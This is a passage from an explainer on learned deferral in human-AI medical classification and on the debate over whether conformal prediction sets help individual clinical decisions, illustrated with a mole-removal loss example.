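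Bondi and colleagues credit early versions of the method to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel in 2017, and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Bondi's group used a simple, related rule that defers photographs whose model scores fall within a set range. They used past human answers to find the range that gave the human-AI team the highest accuracy within a limit on deferrals.

Learning to defer needs human answers for many cases, and those answers may stop being representative when staff change. The people who gave them usually did not know about any deferral, and both deferral experiments suggest that this knowledge changes how people judge. The method minimises total errors but does not guarantee a limit on them. A hospital could add such a limit by testing the finished rule, together with its reviewers, on fresh labelled cases.

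*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports that little research has compared learned rules with uncertainty thresholds. The example above suggests that learned rules can improve most on uncertainty thresholds when different cases are hard for people and for the model. If the same cases are hard for both, as in Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, knowing the reviewer's strengths may change few deferral decisions.

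### Coverage and individual decisions

A person who receives a deferred case still has to decide what to do. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a coverage guarantee gives little help with that decision, because it describes an average over many cases and calibration sets. They note that some applied papers wrongly present the guarantee as a measure of uncertainty for the individual patient. A prediction set also doesn't show how plausible each of its labels is.

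Suppose the loss is 10 for leaving a malignant mole, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0 for a correct decision. A doctor who knows the probability of malignancy should remove the mole if that probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The set {benign, malignant} could describe a mole with a 6% probability of malignancy, which should be left, or one with a 60% probability, which should be removed. Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions by accuracy alone. With these losses, a doctor should remove a mole with a 20% probability of malignancy, even though such moles are usually harmless.

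Kiyani and colleagues gave a decision-theoretic reply in 2025, showing that prediction sets are the best form of advice for someone who wants to limit the worst outcome. Such a person finds the highest loss each action could bring over the labels in the set, then chooses the action whose highest loss is smallest. With {benign, malignant}, removing the mole has a loss of at most 1 and leaving it has a loss of up to 10, so the doctor removes it. With {benign}, the doctor leaves it. The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, and when it does, the actual loss can't exceed the highest loss the doctor considered for the chosen action.

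Hullman and colleagues accept this result but point out that such caution won't suit every decision. For the mole with a 6% probability of malignancy, removal has an expected loss of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for leaving it. The probability of 1 − ε is also an average over cases, so the reply justifies a cautious policy for many patients but doesn't give the risk for any one of them.

The criticism is weaker when the classifier uses a two-label set only to send the case to a person, who can then examine the patient or order another test. It matters more for accepted cases, where the single label determines the outcome and the error rate can be well above ε.
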